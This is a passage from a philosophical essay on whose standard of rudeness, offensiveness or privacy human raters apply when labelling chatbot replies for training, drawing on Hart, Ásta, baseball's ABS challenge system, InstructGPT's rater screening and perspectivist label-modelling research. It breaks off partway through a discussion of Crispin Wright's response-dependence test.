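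For community standards, Coyne recommends keeping the proportion of raters who said yes, because the aim is to estimate how opinion is distributed. A majority label makes a reply that 60 per cent of raters find rude look the same as one that 95 per cent find rude, so training on majority labels doesn't discourage the second more than the first. But if the developer needs to know whether a reply is rude, someone must still decide what proportion is enough, and the survey can't settle that.

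The wording of the question also matters, and here two of Coyne's recommendations conflict. He suggests asking about other people, as in "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" If everyone in our community knew that 60 per cent found the reply rude, they would all answer yes to the equivalent question about rudeness. The developer would record 100 per cent, which would show how sure the raters were that a majority existed but not how divided the community was. To recover the spread, the developer could ask each rater about their own reaction, or ask how many people in a hundred would find the reply rude.

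Both wordings have drawbacks. Asking raters about their own reactions requires a large, representative panel and collects private opinions, whereas Bicchieri's norms depend partly on what people think others approve of. Asking raters about other people gets closer to the norm and requires fewer raters, if they know the community well. Agreement between raters is then useful evidence again, because they are all estimating the same thing, though they may share a false impression of it. A developer who asks only "Is this rude?" will probably get both kinds of answer and be unable to tell them apart.

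### Who belongs, and what happens when they disagree

The most pressing objection to the community view is that "the community" may not refer to any particular group of people. Defining it as the people who share the standard would be circular. It would also mean that no community could ever be divided, because anyone who disagreed about a reply would belong to a different one. Bicchieri's account suggests a better definition, in which a community is a group of people who deal with one another and hold one another to their expectations. One person can belong to several such groups. In her example, members of a motorcycle gang take offence if one of them turns up without a red bandanna, but nobody at their workplaces would.

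This makes rudeness relative to a group and a setting, as the "context C" in Searle's rule already did. The same words can be rude in one place and polite in another, so raters from different communities can disagree and each be right about their own community's standard. Pooling their answers would be a mistake, because the average would not be the standard of any actual community.

Division within a single community is harder to handle. Sometimes the community's expectations are unsettled, and a label of 0.6 records that accurately. At other times opinion differs between groups. Suppose a majority group makes up 80 per cent of a population and a minority group the other 20 per cent, and that 10 per cent of the majority and 90 per cent of the minority find a joke offensive. Overall, 26 per cent of the population finds it offensive, so a majority vote would probably label the joke harmless.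 A random panel of five would include nobody from the minority about a third of the time.

Coyne says that when groups differ like this, the evidence model may require giving some raters extra weight according to their group. This is straightforward if the panel has too few members of the minority, because the weights then correct a poor sample. But if the panel already matches the population, giving the two groups equal weight would raise the figure from 26 to 50 per cent without making it a more accurate estimate of what the population thinks. That would be a decision to count the minority's reactions for more, perhaps because the joke is about them. There may be good reasons for that decision, but they concern fairness or harm and can't come from a survey of attitudes.

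A chatbot has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it talks to people who don't share norms. A direct refusal that seems normal to a user in Rotterdam may seem rude to one in Osaka. With enough raters from each community, a developer could find out what each expects and train the chatbot to adapt to its user. But when a user from one community asks for help writing to someone in another, or gives no sign of where they are from, the developer still has to choose whose expectations the reply should meet.

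## The view that an appointed decision-maker sets the standard: the panel or the developer

If a community is divided, or users come from several communities, someone has to decide what the chatbot should do. On this view, the standard is whatever the appointed decision-maker decides. The decision-maker could be the panel. If six of ten raters call "As I said, the answer is no" rude, their vote makes it rude for training purposes, much as a majority vote makes a bill law. The decision-maker could also be the developer, who writes the instructions and hires raters to apply them.

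One worry about this view is that a decision-maker who sets the standard can never get anything wrong. Legal philosophers have the same worry about supreme courts, whose rulings nobody can overturn.

### Final rulings and infallible ones

Hart (1961) approached the problem through games in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. People can play cricket without an official scorer by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in one sense what the scorer says, since no player's objection can change it. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is a mistake.

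Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say, so the scorer's rulings can't be right or wrong. We can tell which game people are playing from what they mean when they state the score. A cricketer who says "that was a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, without the scorer's authority. In scorer's discretion, a player who says the same thing can only be predicting the scorer's ruling.

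Most people who complain about a panel's verdict seem to treat it like a cricket score, which the scorer can get wrong. When they say that the six raters were wrong about the reply, they usually mean more than that they expected a different vote. A reward model, however, only predicts verdicts. The developer fits it to the recorded scores, and mistaken scores count as much as correct ones.

Even a sober scorer sometimes has to choose, because rules have what Hart calls open texture: they have a core of settled meaning, but at the edge their wording leaves the case open. A few bad rulings within the core don't turn cricket into another game, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game has become "scorer's discretion".

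Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, reviews three senses of "discretion" distinguished by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A decision may require judgment, it may be immune from review, or it may be free of any standard set by the authority in question. A lieutenant who tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men is asking for judgment, while one who says to pick any five has set no standard. Shiner doubts that judges are ever in the position of the sergeant who can pick any five, because courts help to make the law they apply and aren't simply its subordinates. Raters are much more like sergeants than judges are. A developer who asks them which reply best fits its policy is asking for judgment, while one who asks which reply they prefer has set no standard.

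### The umpire's call

The philosopher Ásta gives the decision-maker more power than Hart does. In her book *Categories We Live By*, she argues that people confer social properties on one another and on things. As VanKammen and Rea explain in *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, a group confers a property on something when its members have the authority or standing to do so, are trying to track some underlying feature, which Ásta calls the base property, and perceive the thing, correctly or not, as having that feature.

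Ásta's main example is the strike in baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the pitch should count as a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest. The umpire tries to see where the ball went. An umpire who calls a strike on a ball that missed the zone is wrong about its path, but on her account the pitch is a strike, because the call made it one. Hart would say that the umpire wrongly ruled it a strike and that the ruling stands. The official rules don't settle the matter. Tallarita (2026) points out in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that they define a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire" and then specify where the ball must have gone.

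Ásta's account is probably the best version of the view that the panel sets the standard, because it allows that raters can be mistaken. For example, raters might be trying to track whether a reply slights the user. A rater who skipped the earlier conversation might read "As I said" as a false and sneering claim, when the chatbot had already answered the question. That rater is wrong about what happened, even if the panel's verdict makes the reply rude.

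Raters may disagree, and Ásta says that when people with standing in the same context disagree, they don't confer a stable status. Baseball avoids this by giving one umpire the call. A panel split six to four needs a further rule, such as majority voting, and the developer picks that rule, so some of the power to set the standard lies outside the panel.

VanKammen and Rea ask where the power to confer properties comes from. An umpire gets it from Major League Baseball (MLB), and MLB has it because players, coaches, fans and umpires treat MLB as having it. If authority must always be conferred by people who already have it, the explanation is circular. If some authority doesn't have to be conferred, conferral doesn't fully explain social properties. For raters, the more practical question is whose acceptance their authority rests on. Unlike baseball players, who have agreed to a game in which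 the umpire's call counts, a chatbot's users haven't agreed to let ten contractors decide what is rude.

### When a machine can check the call

Until recently nobody could appeal an umpire's call of a ball or strike. In 2026 MLB introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System, and it explains the rules in *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026). The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet within about two seconds. A tracking system then compares the ball's location with the batter's strike zone, and its result is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

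In the first season, players made 10,557 challenges and overturned 5,686 calls, or 54 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges and batters 49 per cent. Players mostly challenge calls they think are mistaken, so the 54 per cent figure doesn't show how often umpires are wrong overall. In the 2025 spring trial, players challenged only 2.6 per cent of called pitches.

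Hart's supporters can say that the system corrects mistakes umpires had always made, while Ásta's can say that the league has moved some of the power to make a pitch a strike from the umpire to the machine. Both descriptions fit what happens on the field, including the rule that the umpire's call stands if the system fails to track the pitch. Under either description, a player who thinks the umpire misjudged the ball's path can now contest the call.

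To make calls checkable, the league had to define the strike zone exactly. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional box, but the ABS zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, running from 27 per cent to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. MLB had tried a three-dimensional version, but curving pitches nicked its edges and led to inconsistent calls. It had also tried a flat zone at the front of the plate, which counted slow curveballs that landed in the dirt as strikes, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree". People's sense of what a strike looks like therefore helped determine the zone that the machine checks pitches against.

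Umpire Scorecards, an outside website that grades umpires, now also uses MLB's new, exact zone. According to its *Automated Balls and Strikes*, the site used to penalise only near-certain errors because its zone was not necessarily the real one.

Umpires had also been changing the strike zone themselves. Tallarita writes that its upper limit dropped in the 1970s, though the written rules did not change. In 2025 players noticed the zone shrinking again, probably because MLB had changed how it graded umpires and cut its allowance for near misses from two inches to three-quarters of an inch. He concludes that there are good and bad calls, but that their quality depends on shared practices and principles about how people should play the game, as well as on geometry.

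A similar effect is likely when developers grade raters against the developers' own answers. Raters who might lose work for disagreeing with those answers have a reason to learn them, whatever they themselves think of the model's replies.

The baseball case also gives a reason not to expect too much from automation. If a developer made an automated politeness score final, anyone could check a verdict against it. But the developer would first have to decide what counts as polite, which is the question it hired the panel to answer.

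### Why a panel might have authority

Coyne explains how a panel's verdict could bind a developer even if the raters have no special knowledge. In what he calls the authority model, raters give developers reasons to act because of who the raters are. An expert who says that a reply is harmful gives the developer a reason to believe that it is, whereas a panel with authority gives the developer a reason to change the chatbot and doesn't have to claim that it found the correct answer.

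A single contractor has no authority to set the standard. Coyne thinks a group could have it if the group were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". The developer would do better to ask the panel whether the chatbot should be able to produce a reply than whether most people would find the reply offensive. The developer also shouldn't judge the panel by how much its members agree, just as we wouldn't judge a parliament that way.

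One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. They modelled each rater in a dataset separately. Users of the system could then choose which people or groups determined its output, and in what proportions. For a joke about a minority, a developer might give half the jury seats to members of that minority. Gordon and colleagues argued that no classifier can satisfy every user, so someone has to choose. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, an outside group chosen to be representative picked the principles, and a language model applied them.

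I don't think jury learning transfers much authority by itself. If the developer can choose the jurors, it can choose the ones who will give the verdict it wants. Collective Constitutional AI does better, since people outside the company choose the principles. But they don't decide cases, and the outcome of a case can depend a lot on how the principles are applied.

### A trial or a bet

Whether a panel can get things wrong depends on what kind of procedure it is. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with gambling. A trial is supposed to convict people if and only if they are guilty. The right verdict doesn't depend on what the jury decides, so even a well-run trial can reach the wrong one. Gambling has no right result apart from the procedure. If everyone bets freely and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it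 is. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

If the panel is like a trial jury, it can have authority and still be wrong. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's suggestion that we have reason to comply with juries both because they track the truth and because their members are randomly chosen. But then the panel is a fair and reasonably reliable way of applying a standard for rudeness that it doesn't set.

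If the panel is like a fair bet, it does set the standard, but only for the replies it actually votes on. Rawls insisted that people must actually carry out a pure procedure for its result to be fair. If we never made a bet, you don't owe me money just because you would have lost it. Yet in the last step of RLHF, the reward model only predicts what raters would say about replies that no panel will ever vote on. Jury learning also predicts its jurors' votes instead of holding a vote. If only an actual vote can make a reply rude, then none of these replies is rude.

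A defender could say that the standard is what the panel *would* decide. That may be right, but it gives up much of what made the authority model attractive. An actual vote has some authority because people took part in it, and it is less clear why a forecast of their votes should have the same authority, unless the forecast is evidence of something else we care about, such as the community's attitudes.

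Even a properly chosen panel would also have limited authority. It could rule that a chatbot should never say "As I said, the answer is no", but that wouldn't settle whether saying it is rude. Similarly, a parliament can ban a word from television or lift the ban, but neither decision changes whether the word is offensive. Strikes are different because a strike is a status within a game, and the game's rules can give someone the power to assign it.

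Coyne mostly respects this limit. He recommends the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 American presidential election, and not for offensiveness. The panel would decide whether the chatbot should talk about who won, which is itself a matter of fact.

### Raters as stand-ins for the developer

Alternatively, the developer can set the standard. On Coyne's extension model, raters give the verdicts the developer would have given with more time. If the developer thinks a rater has got an item wrong, it has no reason to defer to the rater. It should pick raters who think as it does, test them on items it has already labelled, and drop those who diverge too much.

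OpenAI's researchers did roughly this for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they said they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne reports that they also screened prospective raters by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent, and graded the answers these candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

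The raters whose judgments were used to train InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group whose judgments were not used agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures how closely the raters matched the researchers, who may not have shared a single set of preferences. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier study of summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. The task was different, but if the InstructGPT researchers were no more consistent, some of them could have failed the screening test they set for raters.

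A developer can also change its standard at will. In training, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. In the final evaluation, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Raters could therefore prefer a useful answer to a dangerous request in training and reject it in the evaluation, even if none of them had changed their mind.

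*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) names two ways of instructing raters. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and the differences between them are treated as information. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one view that the dataset's creator has chosen, and departures from it are errors. In an experiment on hate speech, raters with detailed guidelines agreed much more than raters who were asked how they personally felt. A short definition alone didn't produce the same agreement. This is good evidence that detailed guidelines can get raters to apply the same standard, but not that the guidelines are right about what counts as hate speech.

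Developers now publish documents of this kind for their models. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidance for researchers and data labellers. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In constitutional training, an AI model can take the place of the raters and apply the principles itself. Coyne notes that the developer chooses the words, but the model learns what they mean from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on.

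A developer is entitled to decide some things. Coyne thinks a company can choose whether its product has an excited or a neutral tone, because it owns the product and its reputation is at stake. If the developer decides, it is also clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. The drawback is that a few people at a company make choices that affect everyone who uses the chatbot. The developer's power also has the same limit as the panel's, since forbidding a chatbot to use first names doesn't make first names impolite.

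### Claiming a panel's authority while keeping control

Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" for a developer to combine the two models by having a panel that represents the public while also reflecting the developer's preferences. A panel gets its authority from representing the public independently of the developer. The developer destroys that independence if it selects raters who agree with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they disagree.

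This seems right about a single verdict, but developers and panels can still divide the work. Coyne himself compares developers to governments that set up independent agencies. A developer could write the rule that its chatbot must not take sides in politics and let a representative panel decide which replies break it. The panel's authority would be limited, as most authority is. The inconsistency arises only if the developer also removes panellists whose decisions it dislikes.

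Coyne's more serious charge is misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its process doesn't match how the process works. Suppose a company says "the public" decided what its chatbot may say, but it chose the raters because they agreed with its staff. If the chatbot then causes harm, the public seems to share the blame for a decision the company made. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers have called "agency laundering". InstructGPT isn't a good example of misattribution, because its researchers said plainly whose preferences they were using.

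Vague instructions can cause a less deliberate version of the problem. Coyne's example is OpenAI telling its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters could answer for themselves or for most people, as with "Is this rude?", or for the company. The developer could not honestly say that the resulting mixture reflected anyone's standard.

### How much written principles leave to raters

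If the developer's principles set the standard, they should determine most verdicts. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how far a set of principles determines verdicts. They used two public datasets in which raters had chosen between two responses: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. They took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", from the Collective Constitutional AI project. For each pair of responses, they asked the language model GPT-4o which response each principle favoured, if either.

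This gave them three kinds of case. Principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses, as when "be helpful" supports telling someone to take an aspirin and "refer to experts" supports telling them to see a doctor. Otherwise no principle favours either response, so the principles give the rater no guidance. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs.

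Raters can be expected to differ when principles conflict or don't apply. More surprisingly, they often went against the principles even when the principles agreed. On HH-RLHF, raters did this in 28.9 per cent of consensus cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4 per cent of consensus cases when choosing the better response overall, 20.0 per cent when judging helpfulness and 14.0 per cent when judging safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare current practice to a kangaroo court.

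I think this is too harsh, at least on the raters. It would be odd to accuse them of ignoring these 21 principles, which were drawn up after they had finished. According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The word "consensus" also overstates the agreement, because one principle can produce a consensus while the other 20 are indifferent. And GPT-4o may be wrong about what a principle favours. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, but that consensus was made up of its own judgments. They acknowledge that even deciding whether a response is cruel can take discretion.

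The figures are better understood as measuring how far raters' verdicts, made without a particular plausible rulebook, differed from what it would require. The difference is large enough that a developer that published these principles but trained on these verdicts would mislead people about its chatbot's standard.

When principles did conflict, the raters on HH-RLHF sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle won every conflict. Buyl and colleagues then ranked the principles by how strongly each rater or model favoured them. Two reward models trained on the raters' choices ordered 14 and 21 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the raters. The language models they then trained against reward models differed from the raters on 44 and 71 per cent of pairs,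 about the same as before that training. If the raters' choices set the standard, the reward models learned a good deal of it, but the final models in this experiment did not.

### Whether "do not be offensive" leads back to the community

Some rules leave the rater little need to consult anyone else. Coyne quotes one that DeepMind used in 2022, "Do not offer financial advice". A developer can adopt this rule for its own reasons, even if nobody minds getting financial advice from a chatbot. The developer can settle borderline cases by adding a line to the instructions.

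Knowing that the developer wants the chatbot to obey the rule "Do not be offensive" isn't enough to tell a rater what the rule means. "Offensive" is an ordinary word whose use the developer doesn't control, and if offensiveness depends on a community's attitudes, the rater has to consider those attitudes to apply the rule. Coyne allows for this. He says that a developer may simply want to track the community's judgments, and that it should then choose raters for their knowledge of the community instead of their knowledge of the developer. The developer has then decided that offensiveness matters but left others to decide what counts as offensive.

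The developer could try to keep control by defining "offensive" itself. It might give raters a list of banned slurs and topics and tell them to call a reply offensive only if it contains something on the list. Raters could then apply the developer's standard without asking what anyone else thinks. But the list could be a bad account of what is offensive, just as MLB's early automated zones were bad accounts of a strike. If a reply demeans someone without containing anything on the list, it follows the developer's rules, but that doesn't show that the person has no reason to be offended.

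## The view that each rater has a standard of their own

The remaining possibility is that all ten raters judged "As I said, the answer is no" correctly, each by their own standard.

Researchers who work with language data have developed a related approach called perspectivism. Perspectivists keep each rater's label instead of merging the labels into one, and many train models to predict the differences. A developer could do this without thinking that every rater is right. Coyne, for example, recommends keeping the proportion of yes votes as evidence about a community. The stronger claim is that for some tasks the correct label itself varies from person to person. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) write in *When the Majority is Wrong* that a text may "truly be offensive to some people and not to others".

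### From one truth to label variation

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) was an early attack on the idea of a single correct label. Aroyo and Welty asked raters how a medical sentence related a drug to a disease. Some said the sentence described a cause and others a side effect, and even experts had trouble telling which it was. Aroyo and Welty concluded that there was no one true reading. They listed "one truth" and "disagreement is bad" among seven myths about labelling, and argued that detailed guidelines often raise agreement only by forcing raters into choices they don't believe in.

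However, they proposed recording the distribution of a whole crowd's answers, not treating each rater as having a separate truth. They still labelled a rater as low quality if the rater consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with nobody else, so someone with a truly unusual standard would fail that check.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave human label variation its current name. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views can't all hold. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. But a question can have several acceptable answers without each rater having their own standard. If a drawing can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, both labels are acceptable whoever gives them, and "horse" is wrong even for someone who sincerely sees a horse.

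*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports that researchers moved from predicting a consensus label to predicting individual raters' answers, then those of groups, and most recently the full spread of answers.

### Being wrong by one's own standard

If every rater has their own standard, it might seem that no rater can ever make a mistake. Chew and colleagues show how one could. They extend their model of labelling error by replacing the single true value with a separate one for each rater:

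rater's own truth = shared reading of the item + rater's stable departure from it

Suppose most people would rate a reply's rudeness at 4 out of 7, but one rater consistently finds such replies two points ruder. On this view, the correct label for that rater is 6. If the rater is distracted and answers 5, the label is one point too low, even though it is closer to what most people think.

Nobody can observe a rater's own truth directly, so Chew and colleagues used the second round of their sentence-pair data, in which the raters reviewed the labels two months later. They counted an answer as an error if the rater who gave it later rejected it. The data cover textual inference (whether one sentence follows from another), not politeness, offence or any other social norm.

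Raters had departed from the group's label far more often on ambiguous items than on others. Under the new definition, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this to mean that raters found their own readings coherent even when others disagreed. They may be right, but this result also probably follows partly from the definitions, because when a rater rejects their own label, the item has fewer endorsed labels and is less likely to count as ambiguous.

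People's standards may also be unsettled. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency must be carelessness, but some raters may have had no fixed standard for those items.

### A test for one truth or many

Chew and colleagues also devised a test for whether a task behaves as if it had one truth or many. It looks at who accepts whose labels. Each rater acts as a judge of every label, including their own, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation in acceptance comes from each of four sources:

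| Source of variation | What a large figure would mean | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Some people accept labels more readily than others | 1.16 |
| Items | Some items are hard for everyone | 0.94 |
| Pairings of labeller and judge | Some people consistently accept each other's readings | 0.23 |
| Labellers | Some people's labels convince fewer judges | 0.02 |

If there is one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because people make mistakes mainly on hard items. If each labeller has their own truth, the labellers and their pairings with items should explain most of it. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe their data better, but allow that shared difficulty also matters.

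The figures support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. Labellers and pairings together come to about a quarter of the figure for items. The largest figure is for judges, but judges, like examiners, can differ in strictness even when every question has one right answer. The pairings are the best evidence for separate truths, but four of the sixteen are raters judging their own work, which people may favour for other reasons. Chew and colleagues warn that two raters might agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common. A developer could run the same test on politeness by having raters, preferably many more than four, review one another's labels.

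### Training a model to predict one person

An ordinary model receives only the text. If our reply appears ten times in its training data, labeled rude six times and not rude four times, its best prediction is a 0.6 probability of rude for every rater. A model that also receives information about the rater can learn to predict nearly 1 for one person and nearly 0 for another. During training, the developer compares each prediction with that rater's own label instead of the majority label.

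Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, a shared model has a separate output for each rater. In the other, the model learns a list of numbers for each rater from their labels and combines it with a similar list for the text. The second design works better with thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein instead wrote a description of each rater, including their age, race, politics and opinions about online content, and placed it before the text. This cut the average error in predicting a person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on an offensiveness scale of 0 to 4.

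More recent systems make greater use of a rater's past answers. Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the overall winner of a competition to predict individual raters' labels in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. Their system gives a language model a short description of the rater, as many of that rater's past labels as will fit, and the new item. They first trained the model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain, to make it better at learning from examples. They then trained it on the competition's data, using labels from only one rater in each training sequence.

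Sorensen and Choi's system mispredicted 28.9 per cent of raters' judgments about whether a social media reply was ironic, against 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that no other team did significantly better than that guess. The system beat guessing by a wider margin on sarcasm, which raters scored from 1 to 6, with an average error of 16 per cent of the scale against 24 per cent. When Sorensen and Choi left only one past label in the prompt, the error rose to 30.5 per cent on irony and 18.5 per cent on sarcasm. Removing the demographic details made almost no difference. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well such systems would predict the judgments of new raters.

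*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 15 methods on 46 datasets, which included ratings of politeness and hate speech. The more a person disagreed with other raters, the worse the methods predicted that person's labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average squared error rose by about 0.4 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of items a person had labelled made no clear difference. Some of the raters who disagreed most may have been careless, and no method could predict careless labels well. But if the others were carefully applying unusual standards, the methods work worst for the people whose labels perspectivists most want to preserve.

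### The people a message is aimed at

The best reason to want these labels is that averaging can hide the judgments of the people a message is aimed at, as when a joke about a minority is labeled harmless by majority vote. To address this, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a second part of their system that predicts which group a text might harm. The system then predicts how raters from that group would rate the text. The researchers argue that members of the group are usually well placed to judge because they are the most affected and likely have the most relevant experience.

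Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the word "bias" can mislead. If the average rating counts as the truth, any rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. It is then easy to conclude that the rater is prejudiced, when they may know more about the context and the average may reflect other people's prejudice.

This is a strong argument against majority labels, but it doesn't obviously support individual standards. If the majority was wrong about the joke, there was a fact about the joke that it got wrong. But on the individual view, the raters who found the joke harmless made no mistake, since they correctly applied their own standards. A defender can answer that the mistake was to treat their labels as true for everyone, when the joke really was offensive to its targets. That seems right, but as with a divided community,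 giving the targets' standards more weight than the bystanders' needs a further reason, which can't come from anyone's individual standard.

### One reply for several people

It is harder to give each person their own standard for politeness or privacy than for taste, because politeness and privacy govern how people treat one another. Two friends who disagree about coffee can order different drinks, but if a chatbot posts "As I said, the answer is no" in a group chat, everyone reads the same words. The message may be rude to one person and fine to another, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should post it.

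The same is true of privacy. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a colleague's posts reveal about the colleague's health. The user thinks the question is fine, but the colleague would consider the answer private. The chatbot can't satisfy both of them.

People also use these words to make demands on each other. Someone who calls a remark rude usually wants an apology or a change of tone. If "not by my standard" were a complete answer, there would be little reason to complain.

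Perspectivists know they have to deal with this. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that even models built on varied opinions typically produce a single output, and that researchers lack ways to judge it except by comparing it with the merged label. They suggest looking for replies that satisfy several people at once. If one rater wants a reply that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, the chatbot can often write one that is both. The reply "Sorry, that isn't possible" might have satisfied all ten of our raters.

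When no reply satisfies everyone, someone has to choose a rule for combining the standards. Suppose ten people rate two replies for politeness from 1 to 7. Nine give the first reply a 6 and one gives it a 1, for an average of 5.5. All ten give the second reply a 5. A rule that maximises the average favours the first reply, while a rule that protects the person who fares worst favours the second. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether training should aim at an average, at a subgroup, at each person separately or at some more cautious combination. Better predictions of the ratings wouldn't settle which rule to use, because the two rules favour different replies even when the ratings are known exactly.

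### A different reply for each user

A personalised reward model can score the same reply differently for different people because it also receives each user's past choices. If 60 per cent of users prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, a shared reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula will score the blunt reply about 0.4 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then favours bluntness for the other 40 per cent too.

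This is a good answer when someone is talking to a chatbot alone and only their own feelings are at stake. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) holds that, ideally, the user should judge a reply personalised for them. If a user doesn't mind curt replies, a curt reply seems to wrong no one.

Present methods often fail to learn what the user wants. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that receive a user's past comparisons in the prompt. The researchers swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that every response the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The models should have reversed many of their predictions, but they kept about 86 per cent of those they had originally got right. They seemed to rely more on the subjects of the earlier conversations than on which responses the user liked. The researchers instead used each past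 comparison to adjust a small set of the model's weights, with chosen and rejected responses changing them in opposite directions. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

Even with perfect predictions, a developer would still have to decide when to follow them. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give the example of a system that supports misinformation because the user believes it. A user may also enjoy jokes that demean other people and ask the system for some to send to those people.

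Personalisation does not resolve cases where the people affected want incompatible things. In the group chat, the chatbot would need to know whose standard to follow. In the case of the colleague's health, a perfect model of the user would predict that the user approves of the answer, but the colleague may never have used the chatbot. If the developer adds the colleague's standard, the two standards conflict, and neither determines which should prevail.

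## Whether judgment makes something offensive, polite or private, or only detects it

Socrates and Euthyphro could agree on every pious act and still disagree about what makes those acts pious. Likewise, we can't learn from a record of correct verdicts whether careful judges detect rudeness or help to create it, so we need another kind of test.

### Hume's critics

The Scottish philosopher David Hume discusses an early form of this problem in art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He considers the idea that beauty exists only in the mind, so that no one's feelings about a poem can be mistaken, but objects that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. He concludes that the standard is the joint verdict of true critics, who have good sense, delicate feelings, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice.

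He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both think it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The two men detected something that was there whether or not anyone tasted it. But the key doesn't show that a taste of leather is a fault in wine. Whether it is a fault seems to depend on how people respond to it. Hume says that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object, though some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce the feeling. The critics he describes may therefore be detecting those qualities, or their responses may make the qualities count as beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that his old-fashioned terms invite conflicting readings.

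Hume also asks how we could recognise a true critic. He answers that people can argue with evidence about whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice, because these are questions of fact. If he is right, we can choose the judges without first deciding which poems are good.

### Why the conditions come first

Crispin Wright's test begins with a formula, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls provisional because it applies only when certain conditions hold:

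If conditions are proper, then x is F if and only if a suitable person judges that x is F.

The conditions for "red" are ordinary. The object is in plain view, in light like that of a cloudy summer noon, and the person has normal eyesight, pays attention and understands the word.

Wright's formula puts the conditions first. If conditions are proper for judging colour, then something is red if and only if people judge it red. This avoids a problem with the simpler formula, that something is red if and only if people *would* judge it red in proper conditions. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. We need light to judge its colour, but when we switch the light on, it turns green. People would judge it green in proper conditions, so the simpler formula implies that it wasn't red in the dark. Wright's formula applies only once the light is on, so it implies nothing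 about the chameleon's colour in the dark.

### Red and square

The formula can hold for a property that people merely detect very well. Wright therefore adds four requirements that a property must meet before we can say that judgment determines which things have it:

1. Anyone who understands the concept can know by reflection that the formula is true.
2. The conditions are substantial, and don't just amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
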